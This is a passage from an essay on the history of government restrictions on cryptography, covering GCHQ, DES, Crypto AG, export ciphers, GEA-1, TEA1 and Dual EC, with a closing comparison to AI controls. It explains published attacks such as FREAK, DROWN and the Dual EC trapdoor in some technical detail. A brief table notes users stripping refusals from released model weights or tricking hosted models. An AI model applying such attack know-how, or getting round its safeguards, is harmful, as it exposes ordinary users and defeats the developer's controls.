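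Ellis wrote up the proof in January 1970. Nobody could build such tables, so GCHQ needed an arithmetic method that would do the same job, and Ellis was weak in number theory. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one almost four years later. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a scheme in which the recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product to the sender, who uses it to encrypt the message. Only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. The scheme is a special case of RSA.

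Two months later, Malcolm Williamson found a different method, in which the sender and recipient each add a layer of encryption and then each remove their own. Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* notes the drawback that the two sides must transmit three bits for every bit of the message. He later thought of a simpler way for two people to agree on a shared key, but did not write it up until August 1976. Diffie and Hellman published the same method that November, and it now bears their names.

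Open researchers moved faster than GCHQ once they had the basic idea. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described RSA about ten months after Diffie and Hellman first presented public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, while GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. The comparison is rough, because Ellis doesn't record how many of his colleagues worked on the problem. But a secret idea can reach only people with clearances, and GCHQ had to wait until one of them knew the right mathematics. Besides digital signatures, open researchers invented a family of public-key systems based on the "knapsack problem", which GCHQ had not thought of, though these systems turned out to be weak.

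GCHQ seems to have made little use of its discovery. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) blames the high cost of computing at the time. In the early 1970s, before the internet made public-key cryptography essential, an agency with couriers could manage without it. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Ellis told Diffie only that "you did more with it than we did" when they met in 1982.

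GCHQ kept the secret until December 1997, twenty years after outsiders had published RSA. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier 1998) reports that Ellis died a few days before the announcement. Ellis had written that agencies normally reveal such work only once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. It is hard to see what benefit remained after about 1980, beyond hiding how much GCHQ had known. Hannigan admitted the agency was "not instinctively keen" to share with academics, and said it had since published several of Cocks's later results promptly.

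### The design of the Data Encryption Standard

The NSA had more influence on commercial cryptography than GCHQ because it worked with a company. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to protect messages from its cash machines. The IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already designed a cipher called Lucifer, and IBM formed a group under Walter Tuchman to develop it. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked industry to propose a federal encryption standard. The first proposals were disappointing, so the NSA began designing a cipher itself. Then Howard Rosenblum, one of its deputy directors, discovered what Tuchman was doing. According to Johnson, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work with it on the cipher.

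NSA staff disagreed about whether to help. Supporters could cite Frank Rowlett, a veteran codebreaker who had long argued that protecting a country's own messages matters more in the long run than reading an enemy's. Once the agency had decided to take part, some also saw an advantage for codebreaking, because a single influential cipher might drive out its competitors and leave the NSA with fewer systems to break. The agency also got a shorter key, though at 56 bits rather than the 48 it wanted.

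In his 1979 speech, Inman called the accusation that the NSA had weakened DES "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs describes this denial as misleading, if not incorrect, given what the agency's own history says about the key. Inman later explained that the aim was to protect individuals and companies against everyone except a country making a dedicated effort to break the cipher. That is a fair description of DES in 1977. By the early 1990s it was the most widely used cipher in the world, so a small group at IBM and the NSA had set the level of protection for banks almost everywhere. The NSA had proposed a more sophisticated replacement in 1987, but the banks had spent too much on DES to want a change.

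### Differential cryptanalysis

The same experts made the rest of the cipher stronger than outsiders could tell. Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the IBM team knew by 1974 of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed DES to resist it. He had a reputation to defend, but anyone can check his mathematics against the published cipher.

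DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into half of the message and feeds the result through eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, which turn six bits into four. Differential cryptanalysis tracks the difference between two messages, because unknown key bits affect every table and make a single message hard to follow. The cipher mixes in the key with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. When the attacker compares the two messages, the key k cancels out, because (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The tables also turn some input differences into particular output differences unusually often. In one DES table, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100, and eight of those pairs produce outputs that differ by 0010, when an even spread would give two. The attacker links likely steps such as this into a path through the whole cipher, gets the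 target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages with the right starting difference, and uses the pairs that end with the predicted difference to work out bits of the key.

IBM chose the tables so that no output difference could come from more than eight of the 32 pairs. Each table on the attacker's path therefore cuts the chance of success to a quarter or less, and other design rules made small differences spread quickly to many tables. The best remaining path works for two rounds about once in 234 tries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack openly, needed the path to hold for twelve rounds, which has odds of one in 234⁶. This matches their estimate of about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages. Trying every key takes more steps, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, but attackers can do that on their own computers. Differential cryptanalysis requires the victim's machine to encrypt more than a thousand trillion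 bytes chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

After discussions with the NSA, IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Publishing the reasons would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and so reduced the American lead over other countries. The secret lasted until 1990, when Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir, who had been working on the idea since 1988, soon followed with several papers. Because IBM did not explain the design, people could suspect that the cipher's tables hid a trap door for the NSA. Hellman and several colleagues had worked out some of the design rules from the tables as early as 1976, but they could not know what the rules were for.

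The secrecy also left other designers' ciphers exposed to the attack. NTT's engineers evidently did not know about it when they designed FEAL, more than ten years after IBM had learned to defend against it.

Even the insiders missed linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It needs less text than Biham and Shamir's attack, and the attacker does not have to choose the text. One of IBM's design rules happened to give some protection, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not adopted a stronger rule that would have given more. He still thought trying every key was easier than linear cryptanalysis, so the short key the NSA had pushed for was a bigger weakness than anything else in the design.

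### Crypto AG

An agency can also gain a lead by controlling what other governments buy. Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, made a fortune in the Second World War by licensing a cipher machine to the US Army, and he opened Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. *Operation RUBICON*, a Crypto Museum history by two researchers who advised the journalists who exposed Crypto AG, describes how American agencies gradually took control of the company.

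It began with a friendship between Hagelin and William Friedman, later the NSA's chief cryptologist. In 1950 Friedman proposed paying Hagelin to sell only machines whose messages the Americans could read. His superiors did not trust Hagelin and rejected the plan, but an unwritten understanding developed anyway. In 1960 Hagelin signed a contract with the CIA that let him sell anything to NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland, but restricted sales to other countries according to a chart. The CIA paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

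At first the Americans only wanted to keep the best machines away from certain countries. Then they began to alter the products:

- **Manuals:** The NSA and the CIA agreed to rewrite the instructions so that different customers would learn different ideas of how to use a machine securely.
- **Mechanical machines:** Peter Jenks of the NSA changed how the wheels of one model moved. The new pattern took longer to repeat, so it looked more secure, but Jenks could predict it. Crypto AG advertised the result as an improvement and customers ordered it in quantity.
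- **Electronic machines:** The NSA designed the encryption itself. Its output looked random to customers, but the agency could break it with specially built equipment.

Hagelin even persuaded Brazil to exchange machines that were theoretically unbreakable for a model the Americans could read.

In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million. They hid their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein and a German trustee. Most of the staff did not know who owned it, which caused problems because the engineers kept improving machines for any customer who asked. The partners did not fully trust each other. In 1972 the NSA refused to tell the Germans how to break a machine it had designed before the purchase. It agreed the next year, but only on condition that nobody wrote anything down.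 The CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

Crypto AG sold to some 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several South American governments, according to Daily Sabah (2020). The full story came out in February 2020, when German, Swiss and American journalists reported on a secret CIA history of the operation. That November, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) published its findings in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). The committee judged the CIA history authentic, though careless about Swiss details. It also found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993 and had used the weaknesses to read other countries' messages.

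*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a partial translation with commentary, says that the secret stayed with the head of the Swiss intelligence service and at most two other employees. The service did not tell any defence minister until the one in office in 2019. When it briefed the oversight committee about cryptology in 2007 and 2009, it did not mention the company.

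The operation continued despite several partial leaks. Swiss police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported on a meeting twenty years earlier between the company's staff and members of a firm that the NSA and the CIA used as cover. Yet Swiss intelligence was still collecting details of the weakened machines after 2001, so some customers had presumably kept using them.

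The owners could not keep the weaknesses to themselves. From 1976 Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged the weakened algorithms so that they could all read diplomatic messages. Switzerland profited from Crypto AG's machines, but a second Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, sold insecure devices to Swiss federal agencies and to the bank UBS.

### The advantage to RSA Data Security

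The 1992 export deal favoured a private company more openly, because RSA Data Security owned both of the approved 40-bit ciphers, RC2 and RC4. A software maker that wanted quick export approval had to get its cipher from RSA Data Security, while a rival with an equally weak cipher could not assure its customers of quick approval. Netscape used RC4 in the browser it distributed worldwide.

The value of this advantage is hard to estimate because the company sold the two ciphers together with its public-key methods. The American patent on RSA did not expire until September 2000, so many software makers would have needed a licence from the company regardless of the export rules.

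RSA Data Security's exclusive control of the ciphers did not last long either. Someone anonymously posted working code for RC4 on the internet in September 1994, and code for RC2 followed in 1996, so programmers could write their own compatible versions. Nor did the government consistently favour the company, since it passed over RSA for its digital-signature standard in 1994. The deal probably gave RSA Data Security a useful selling point for a few years, but its patent gave it a much stronger advantage.

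The deal more clearly affected who could check the ciphers. Until the leaks, the government steered exporters towards designs that independent cryptographers could not examine. Companies had already built RC4 into their products by the time outsiders could study it freely.

### How long the leads lasted

The table compares when insiders and outsiders reached the same results. It leaves out Crypto AG because its secret was about particular products, and RC2 and RC4 because they leaked and so provide no evidence about independent rediscovery.

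| Result | Known in secret | Published openly | Lead | Insiders' disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The possibility of public-key encryption | January 1970, Ellis | June 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years 5 months | 1997 |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973, Cocks | April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 years 4 months | 1997 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Written up August 1976, Williamson | November 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 3 months from the write-up, but under 3 years from the idea | 1997 |
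| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest, IBM | 1990, Murphy, then Biham and Shamir | About 16 years | 1994 |

These leads may be shorter than usual. A secret result can appear in the table only if outsiders also found it and the insiders then admitted they had it first. The table omits anything the agencies discovered that nobody else has found.

The lead was probably 3 years in one case and 16 in the other because more outsiders were working on the first problem. Computer networks made the problem of sharing keys obvious to anyone who thought about them, and Diffie and Hellman set out to solve it. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a type of cipher that few outsiders studied in the 1970s, and IBM had withheld the design rules that might have led them to it. A 16-year lead would have been harder to keep once public research had grown from a few dozen researchers to hundreds.

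An agency can also lose its lead without outsiders rediscovering what it knows. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed its ciphers and supplied the new ones to North Korea, and American codebreakers could not read North Korean messages during the Korean War. Expertise can decay too. According to Johnson, the 1979 panel that found NSA codebreaking against Third World countries at its peak also warned that many important codebreakers had retired without effective replacements. An agency can't simply hire replacements from a university when the skill is secret.

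### The case for concentration

The best argument for concentrating expertise is that a few very good reviewers can do what many ordinary ones cannot. DES withstood differential cryptanalysis 16 years after its designers had prepared for it, while FEAL, which came from a large and capable company, did not. Similarly, GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to Swiss agencies, and it credits the agencies' ability to inspect the devices and even influence their design.

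But users also have to trust the reviewers' motives. The NSA helped strengthen DES while pressing for a shorter key, and the public could not tell whether it was trying to protect the cipher or weaken it. Inman's denial in 1979 made later reassurances harder to believe.

The other argument is that secret expertise produced valuable intelligence. Swissinfo reports that messages from Crypto AG machines affected the course of the Iran hostage crisis that began in 1979, and that the machines' weaknesses also helped Switzerland when Libya held Swiss hostages. The CIA's own history calls the operation the "intelligence coup of the century", according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The CIA was praising its own work, and outsiders can't measure how much the intelligence affected events. Still, the agency kept investing in Crypto AG for decades, through three successive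 arrangements, which suggests that it considered the intelligence worth the expense.

Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, asks what American officials knew about human rights abuses from the messages they read, and whether they had a duty to expose or stop them. Because the operation was kept secret to protect the source, hardly anyone could ask these questions while it was running.

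The gains also harmed customers who lacked their own experts. A government that employed enough good cryptographers could design its own machines or test the ones it bought. The countries that relied on Crypto AG's sales staff and manuals had no independent way to check their machines.

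## Effects on the security of ordinary communications

Crypto AG sold its weakened machines to governments that other governments wanted to spy on, but most people who used weakened cryptography were online shoppers, phone users and police officers, few of whom interested any intelligence agency. The effect on them is easier to measure than the effect on those governments, because researchers later scanned the internet for weakened encryption and took apart phones and radios that contained it.

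### Searching the 56-bit keys

In the late 1990s, DES still protected bank transfers and much else with the 56-bit key length the NSA had negotiated. In 1997, volunteers found one DES key by running thousands of ordinary computers for months, and American officials cited the amount of work this took as evidence that DES was hard to break.

EFF, the digital-rights group, then built a key-searching machine for less than $250,000. Its roughly 1,800 custom chips tried about 90 billion keys a second. In July 1998 it found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. A full search would have taken about nine days. The machine was slower than Blaze and colleagues had predicted for a similar budget, but it showed that a small non-profit group could break the federal standard. Six months later it found another key in 22 hours with the help of about 100,000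 volunteers' computers.

American companies could not export DES freely until two months after the machine's first success, which had shown that DES was too weak. The harm to DES users is unclear, since no criminal is publicly known to have stolen money by searching for a DES key, and thieves had easier methods.

### Export ciphers that outlived the export rules

When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and the server first agree on a cipher. Each supports a list of ciphers, and they are supposed to pick the strongest one they share. The protocol for this was called SSL in the 1990s and is now called TLS. Its early versions included export-grade options, with 40-bit keys for messages and 512-bit public keys.

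The rules of 2000 removed the reason for these options, but the options stayed in use. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) explains that a later version of TLS dropped them and browsers stopped offering them. But the software libraries that handle TLS kept the old code, and many servers still accepted the weak ciphers. An operator who switched them off risked losing visitors with old browsers, while leaving them on seemed harmless because a modern browser would never choose one. In 2015 and 2016, researchers published three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, which showed that leaving them on was unsafe.

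FREAK relied on a bug in browsers. An attacker who controlled part of the network intercepted a browser's request for normal RSA encryption and asked the server for the export version instead, so the server sent back a 512-bit public key. The browser should have rejected a key it had not requested, but Safari, Internet Explorer and several others accepted it. The attacker could then split the 512-bit number into its prime factors and use them to read and alter everything on the connection. Factoring a number that size had been a research feat in 1999, but by 2015 it took a few hours on rented computers.

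Servers often kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could break it once and use it for days. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the export-grade key on the NSA's own website. This let them insert content into the site but not access the agency's internal network. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the White House site and the FBI's tip page were vulnerable too.

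Logjam worked even when the browser had no fault. It attacked the Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a key, in which the server signs the numbers it sends but not the name of the cipher it has chosen. An attacker could therefore request the export version from the server and pass the reply off to the browser as the normal one. The method depends on a large prime number, and most servers used one of a few standard primes. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, spent about a week of computing on each of the two most common 512-bit primes, after which they could break a single connection in about 70 seconds. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 92 per cent used one of these two primes, largely because one of them came built into Apache, a widely used web server program.

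DROWN could break connections that used full-strength encryption, as Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, showed. It worked if the server, or any other machine with the same RSA key, still accepted SSLv2, a version of the protocol from the mid-1990s. The steps were:

1. The attacker recorded about 1,000 modern connections, each of which began with a secret encrypted under the server's RSA key.
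2. The attacker sent altered copies of these encrypted secrets to the machine that accepted SSLv2, over about 40,000 connections.
3. That machine decrypted each one and replied with a message protected by a 40-bit export key. The attacker found the 40-bit key by trying every possibility, which revealed part of the decrypted text.
4. The attacker combined these fragments until one of the 1,000 recorded connections could be read.

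Aviram and colleagues decrypted one connection in a thousand, and a single connection can contain a password. The attack took under eight hours and used $440 of rented computing.

Researchers measured the damage by connecting to servers across the internet and checking which encryption they would accept. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who repeated their scan daily. A browser-trusted certificate is a digital document that lets a browser confirm a site's identity, so ordinary visitors are most likely to use servers that have one.

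| Attack | Date of scan | All secure web servers | Servers with browser-trusted certificates | Top million sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | March 2015 | Not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | January–February 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

These figures are shares of servers open to attack, and nobody knows how many were attacked. The attacker also had to be able to intercept the victim's traffic. Some of the exposure was easy to fix. Most of the servers open to FREAK belonged to companies such as Akamai that deliver web pages for many other sites. After these companies changed their settings, the share of trusted servers at risk soon fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent.

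The export rules explain why the weak ciphers existed, but not why so many servers accepted them 15 years later. Only 17 per cent of secure web servers accepted SSLv2, but 33 per cent were vulnerable to the DROWN attack because many of the others shared an RSA key with a machine that accepted it. A bug in OpenSSL, the free encryption library, also made some servers accept export ciphers after their operators had switched them off.

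Another OpenSSL bug shows how hard it is to separate the harm caused by export rules from the harm caused by programming errors. To meet the export rules, SSLv2 let a browser send most of its key unencrypted, so that only 40 bits stayed secret. OpenSSL mistakenly allowed this with strong ciphers too, which let attackers run the DROWN attack in under a minute on one ordinary computer. A programmer made this mistake in code that existed only because of the export rules.

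### GEA-1 in mobile data

Website operators could look up which ciphers their servers accepted, and anyone could find out how long the keys were. Phone users could not check the strength of GEA-1, a cipher for mobile internet connections, because its design was secret. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed it in 1998 with a 64-bit key. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) report that they obtained the design from an anonymous source and found that the cipher gave only 40 bits of protection.

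The cipher uses the key to set the starting contents of three registers, which are short rows of bits, and then combines their output to scramble the data. Two of the registers hold 64 bits in total and should have about 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but the procedure that fills them allows only 2⁴⁰. An attacker who can guess 65 bits of the combined output, for instance from the predictable start of an internet message, can search those states on ordinary hardware.

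Beierle and colleagues tested a million random variations on the registers' design, and none was nearly this weak. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) compares the odds of the weakness arising by accident to those of winning the German lottery jackpot twice in a row.

The link between GEA-1's weakness and export rules is strong but partly circumstantial. ETSI's report on the design says the cipher had to be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time, but does not give a maximum strength. A French decree of 1998 let people use and import encryption without permission if an attacker could try all its keys in at most 2⁴⁰ attempts, which is exactly the strength of GEA-1. ETSI designed a successor, GEA-2, about a year after GEA-1, when export controls had loosened. GEA-2 does not have the same weakness, and its other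 flaws look unintentional.

ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found it in all six models they tested, which were released between 2016 and 2018 and included two iPhones. The danger was small by then, because none of 100 surveyed network operators preferred GEA-1 and most internet traffic had a second layer of encryption. But an attacker could still record internet traffic encrypted with a stronger cipher, then use a fake base station to switch the phone to GEA-1 and recover the key to the recorded traffic. The harm was probably greater in the early 2000s, when few websites used encryption. On a network that relied on GEA-1, someone nearby with the right equipment and knowledge of the cipher could have read nearly everything a phone sent.

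### TEA1 in police and emergency radio

In 1995, ETSI also standardised TETRA, a radio system for police, emergency services, armed forces and industry. *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, a conference presentation (Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer, 2023), reports that most of the world's police forces use it. Its four original ciphers were secret, and manufacturers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see them. European emergency services got the TEA2 cipher, and those in approved countries elsewhere got TEA3. TEA1 was for everyone else, including police in countries such as Iran and operators of pipelines, railways and power grids, some in the United States.

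The same three researchers, from the Dutch company Midnight Blue, broke into a Motorola radio and extracted the ciphers. In *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), they report that someone had deliberately weakened TEA1. Its key is 80 bits long, but code published by Crypto Museum shows that the cipher feeds the key into a 32-bit register. The register has only 2³² possible states, and a laptop can try them all in less than a minute.

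In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, confirmed that the key was shortened because a cipher with 80 bits of real strength "wouldn't be exportable". He objected to the word "backdoor". He said that manufacturers knew about the shorter key, but that the information wasn't public and customers had to judge their own security. It is hard to see how customers could have done so when the product was advertised as having 80 bits.

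Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, which is very unlikely. Finding a 32-bit key takes 1/256 of the work of finding a 40-bit one, so the $400 add-on card that Blaze and colleagues described in the 1990s would have needed little more than a minute. The cipher's secrecy protected TEA1's users more than the key did, but not against everyone. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) mentions a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 that described the encryption in TETRA radios for Iran as "less than 40-bits", so American diplomats knew about the weakness 17 years before the public did.

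Export rules were only one of TETRA's problems. Meijer and colleagues found five serious flaws. One of the worst was in the published part of the standard, but they suspect that the secrecy around the ciphers discouraged researchers from examining the system at all.

ETSI responded with three new ciphers, which it also kept secret at first. After criticism, it agreed in November 2023 to publish all of them, and outsiders soon raised further concerns. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, a 2024 study, notes parallels between TEA7, one of the new ciphers, and TEA1's key reduction.

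Murgatroyd had advised users who needed high security to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects a message all the way from one radio to another. In August 2025 the Midnight Blue researchers reported on one product that provides it. According to the news report *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, the product starts with a stronger key than TEA1's but then cuts it to 56 bits, the length EFF's machine had searched in 1998. The researchers examined only one implementation, so other products may be better, but buyers again had little way to tell which.

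### Dual EC and the Juniper break-in

Anyone with enough computing power can break a weak key, so a more sophisticated approach is to hide a weakness that only someone with a secret number can use. Cryptographers strongly suspect that the NSA did this with Dual EC, a random-number generator that became part of a federal standard in 2006. Encryption programs need unpredictable numbers to make keys, so someone who can predict a program's random numbers can often work out its keys.

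Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. The generator keeps a secret number s. In simplified form, it calculates sQ and outputs all but 16 bits of the result, then calculates sP to get its next secret number. Someone who chose the points so that P = dQ and kept d can multiply sQ by d to get dsQ = sP, the generator's next secret number. That person can then predict every number the generator produces. Nobody else can find d from P and Q in practice. The 16 missing bits add little protection, because the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities for them.

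Two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007 but could not tell whether anyone knew d. The NSA had supplied the points. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described efforts to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. Reuters then reported that RSA Data Security's successor had accepted $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. The standards agency withdrew the generator in 2014.

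Juniper Networks, an American company, added Dual EC in 2008 to its NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypted traffic between an organisation's offices. Juniper used its own value of Q and said it passed the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the weakness. But a programming error meant the second generator never ran.

In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a value of their own. If they knew the matching d, as seems likely, they could record the traffic of Juniper's customers and decrypt it. Juniper did not discover the change until December 2015. Bloomberg later reported that the intruders belonged to a Chinese hacking group.

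The Juniper case is the best evidence that an agency cannot keep a hidden weakness for itself. The intruders didn't need the NSA's secret number, if the NSA had one. They only had to change one value in Dual EC, which was already built to be predictable to whoever chose that value. They did have to break into Juniper first, and intruders with that much access could have inserted some other weakness. But Dual EC made their change much harder to notice, because the altered code looked almost the same as before.

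### What intelligence agencies gained

Some of this weakness produced intelligence, though Crypto AG is by far the best-documented example. Other leaked documents describe Australia collecting Indonesian security forces' TETRA communications during a climate conference in 2007, and Britain collecting TETRA traffic in Argentina in 2010. They do not show whether the radios used encryption or, if so, which cipher, so TEA1's weakness may have played no part. Murgatroyd told Zetter he knew of no attacks on TETRA, but conceded that an intelligence agency would not have told him about them.

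The Snowden documents also describe an NSA system for decrypting virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that companies use to connect their offices. Adrian and colleagues argue that the agency may have done this by breaking a widely used 1,024-bit prime, using the method with which they had broken 512-bit primes. They estimate that the hardware would cost about $13 million, and that breaking one such prime would make it possible to decrypt connections to two-thirds of the VPN servers in their scan. The documents are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. If this explanation is right, the NSA gained a great deal from a weakness that export rules had not required, since 1,024 bits was then a normal length.

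No public record shows how much intelligence the NSA got from 40-bit browsers or 56-bit exports. The amount may have been large, so the lack of a record should not count as evidence that the controls had no benefit.

### Bugs, neglect and missing encryption

Much insecurity had causes other than restrictions on cryptography. Beurdouche and colleagues found FREAK while testing eight TLS libraries, six of which had serious flaws. Several were unrelated to export ciphers. One let an attacker impersonate any website to Java programs by leaving out the messages that prove the site's identity. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed the private keys on many servers, was also an ordinary programming mistake.

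Adrian and colleagues found that breaking every 512-bit prime would have given an attacker access to 8.4 per cent of the top million secure sites, while breaking the single most common 1,024-bit prime would have given access to 37 per cent. Breaking the 1,024-bit prime would have cost far more, so the weakness of the 512-bit export-grade primes was still the more urgent problem for anyone worried about ordinary criminals.

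Many systems also had no encryption for the restrictions to weaken. In the survey of mobile operators, 38 of 100 still preferred to send data unencrypted, which is less secure than using GEA-1. Mail servers often accepted obsolete ciphers because the alternative was to send messages unencrypted. A 40-bit cipher gave some protection against a casual eavesdropper, and was worse than no encryption only if it persuaded people to send secrets they would otherwise have kept off the network.

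### Weakened products and withheld research

Nearly all the documented harm in these cases came from products or standards that someone had weakened. The attempts to suppress research in the 1970s caused no comparable documented harm. The clearest counterexample is FEAL, the Japanese cipher whose designers might have protected it against a known attack if IBM had not kept that attack quiet, but there is no sign that FEAL's failure hurt the public as much as the export ciphers did.

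The difference makes sense because withholding a discovery does not weaken existing products, and attackers usually lack the discovery too. Weakening a product, by contrast, exposes everyone who buys it, and the exposure grows as computers get faster.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the weakened products, since researchers can find bad ciphers by scanning but have no similar way to count the defences that nobody invented because the necessary result was secret. The government also failed to suppress most of the research it worried about, so this period offers little evidence of how successful suppression would have affected security.

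Weakened products were more dangerous when the weakness was secret. Netscape's 40-bit key limit was public, and Doligez's attack in 1995 helped teach customers to ask for stronger encryption. Police forces and power companies that depended on the TEA1 radio cipher had no public warning for 28 years that it had been secretly weakened.

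## When restricting knowledge works

Opponents of AI controls often draw a short argument from the history of cryptography:

1. Controls on cryptography failed.
2. AI is like cryptography.
3. So controls on AI will fail.

The first premise is true of only some of the controls. The NSA could not stop open research, but export licences kept strong encryption out of most foreigners' software for years. So even if AI were exactly like cryptography, the history would suggest that some AI controls can delay the spread of dangerous information, though probably while making ordinary users less secure.

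The second premise had early support from AI researchers. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI and cryptography both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. They thought governments might by default control AI much as they had controlled cryptography, and warned that this "may well be a path we should avoid".

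The point about hardware holds up least well today. Any personal computer of the 1990s could run a strong cipher, but training a leading AI model requires many specialised chips. Brundage and colleagues noticed that AI was moving to such chips, and asked whether governments could monitor computing hardware as they monitor nuclear material.

Encryption protects whoever uses it, and governments objected because that included criminals and foreign states. An AI model, by contrast, can take part in an attack, for example by writing code to break into a computer. Weakening encryption therefore exposed everyone who relied on it, whereas a model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious mainly inconveniences the few people who need the answer to develop vaccines or other defences.

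Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the causes of failure also applied to AI. Cryptographic software cost almost nothing to copy, ran on equipment people already owned, and was available from foreign suppliers. The table compares it with five other kinds of knowledge or technology that someone might restrict. Most entries are rough judgements because few people have measured how fast outsiders rediscover secrets.

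| What someone might restrict | Cost of copying | Inputs needed besides knowledge | Independent rediscovery | Suppliers outside the control | Can defenders repair the weakness? | Worst misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic software | Almost nothing | An ordinary computer | From months to about 16 years for known secret results | Many by 1993 | Not applicable, though agencies can exploit users' mistakes | Criminals and hostile states hide their plans |
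| Model weights | Almost nothing | Enough chips to run the model | Months, by training a similar model | Yes, mostly in China | Not in copies already released | Any harm the model can help with once users remove its refusals |
| Hosted models | High, because users never receive the weights | An account | Months, as for weights | Yes, mostly in China | Yes, the developer can change filters or cut off users | Any harm the model can help with when users trick it |
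| AI training methods | Low | Many chips, data and skilled staff | Probably months to a few years | Yes, AI companies in several countries | No | A hostile group builds its own dangerous model |
| Software vulnerabilities | Almost nothing | A target and some skill | Slow in older studies, sometimes within weeks now that people search with AI | Anyone who can study the program | Usually, often within weeks | Attackers shut down hospitals or power grids |
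| Biological-weapons information | Almost nothing | A laboratory, materials and practical skill | Slow for amateurs, faster for experts | Yes, laboratories in many countries | Only partly, since some diseases have no vaccine | A pandemic |

### Scarce chips and hosted models

AI's need for scarce chips is the strongest reason to doubt the analogy with cryptography. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that companies use to develop and run the most advanced models. No government ever had comparable control over encryption equipment.

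Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology in *Superintelligence Strategy*. In their comparison, chips correspond to uranium. A government that knows where the chips are can keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, even if the science is public.

Nuclear research also offers a better precedent for secrecy than cryptography does. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how physicists began to withhold papers in 1940, before the government required it. Leo Szilard may have been the first. Probably the most important withheld paper reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which determines whether carbon is useful in a reactor. German physicists rejected carbon after a faulty measurement, so the American result might have helped them. But the physicists were a small group who feared the same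 enemy, and secrecy was not the only barrier, since anyone building a bomb also needed rare materials.

The comparison with uranium has limits too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, explains that governments can monitor chips largely because making them is complex and centralised. It concedes that preventing dangerous training would be much harder if a few chips were enough, or if developers could spread the work over many small sites. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the shortage of chips gives much less protection once someone leaks or publishes the weights. The weights then resemble encryption software fairly closely.

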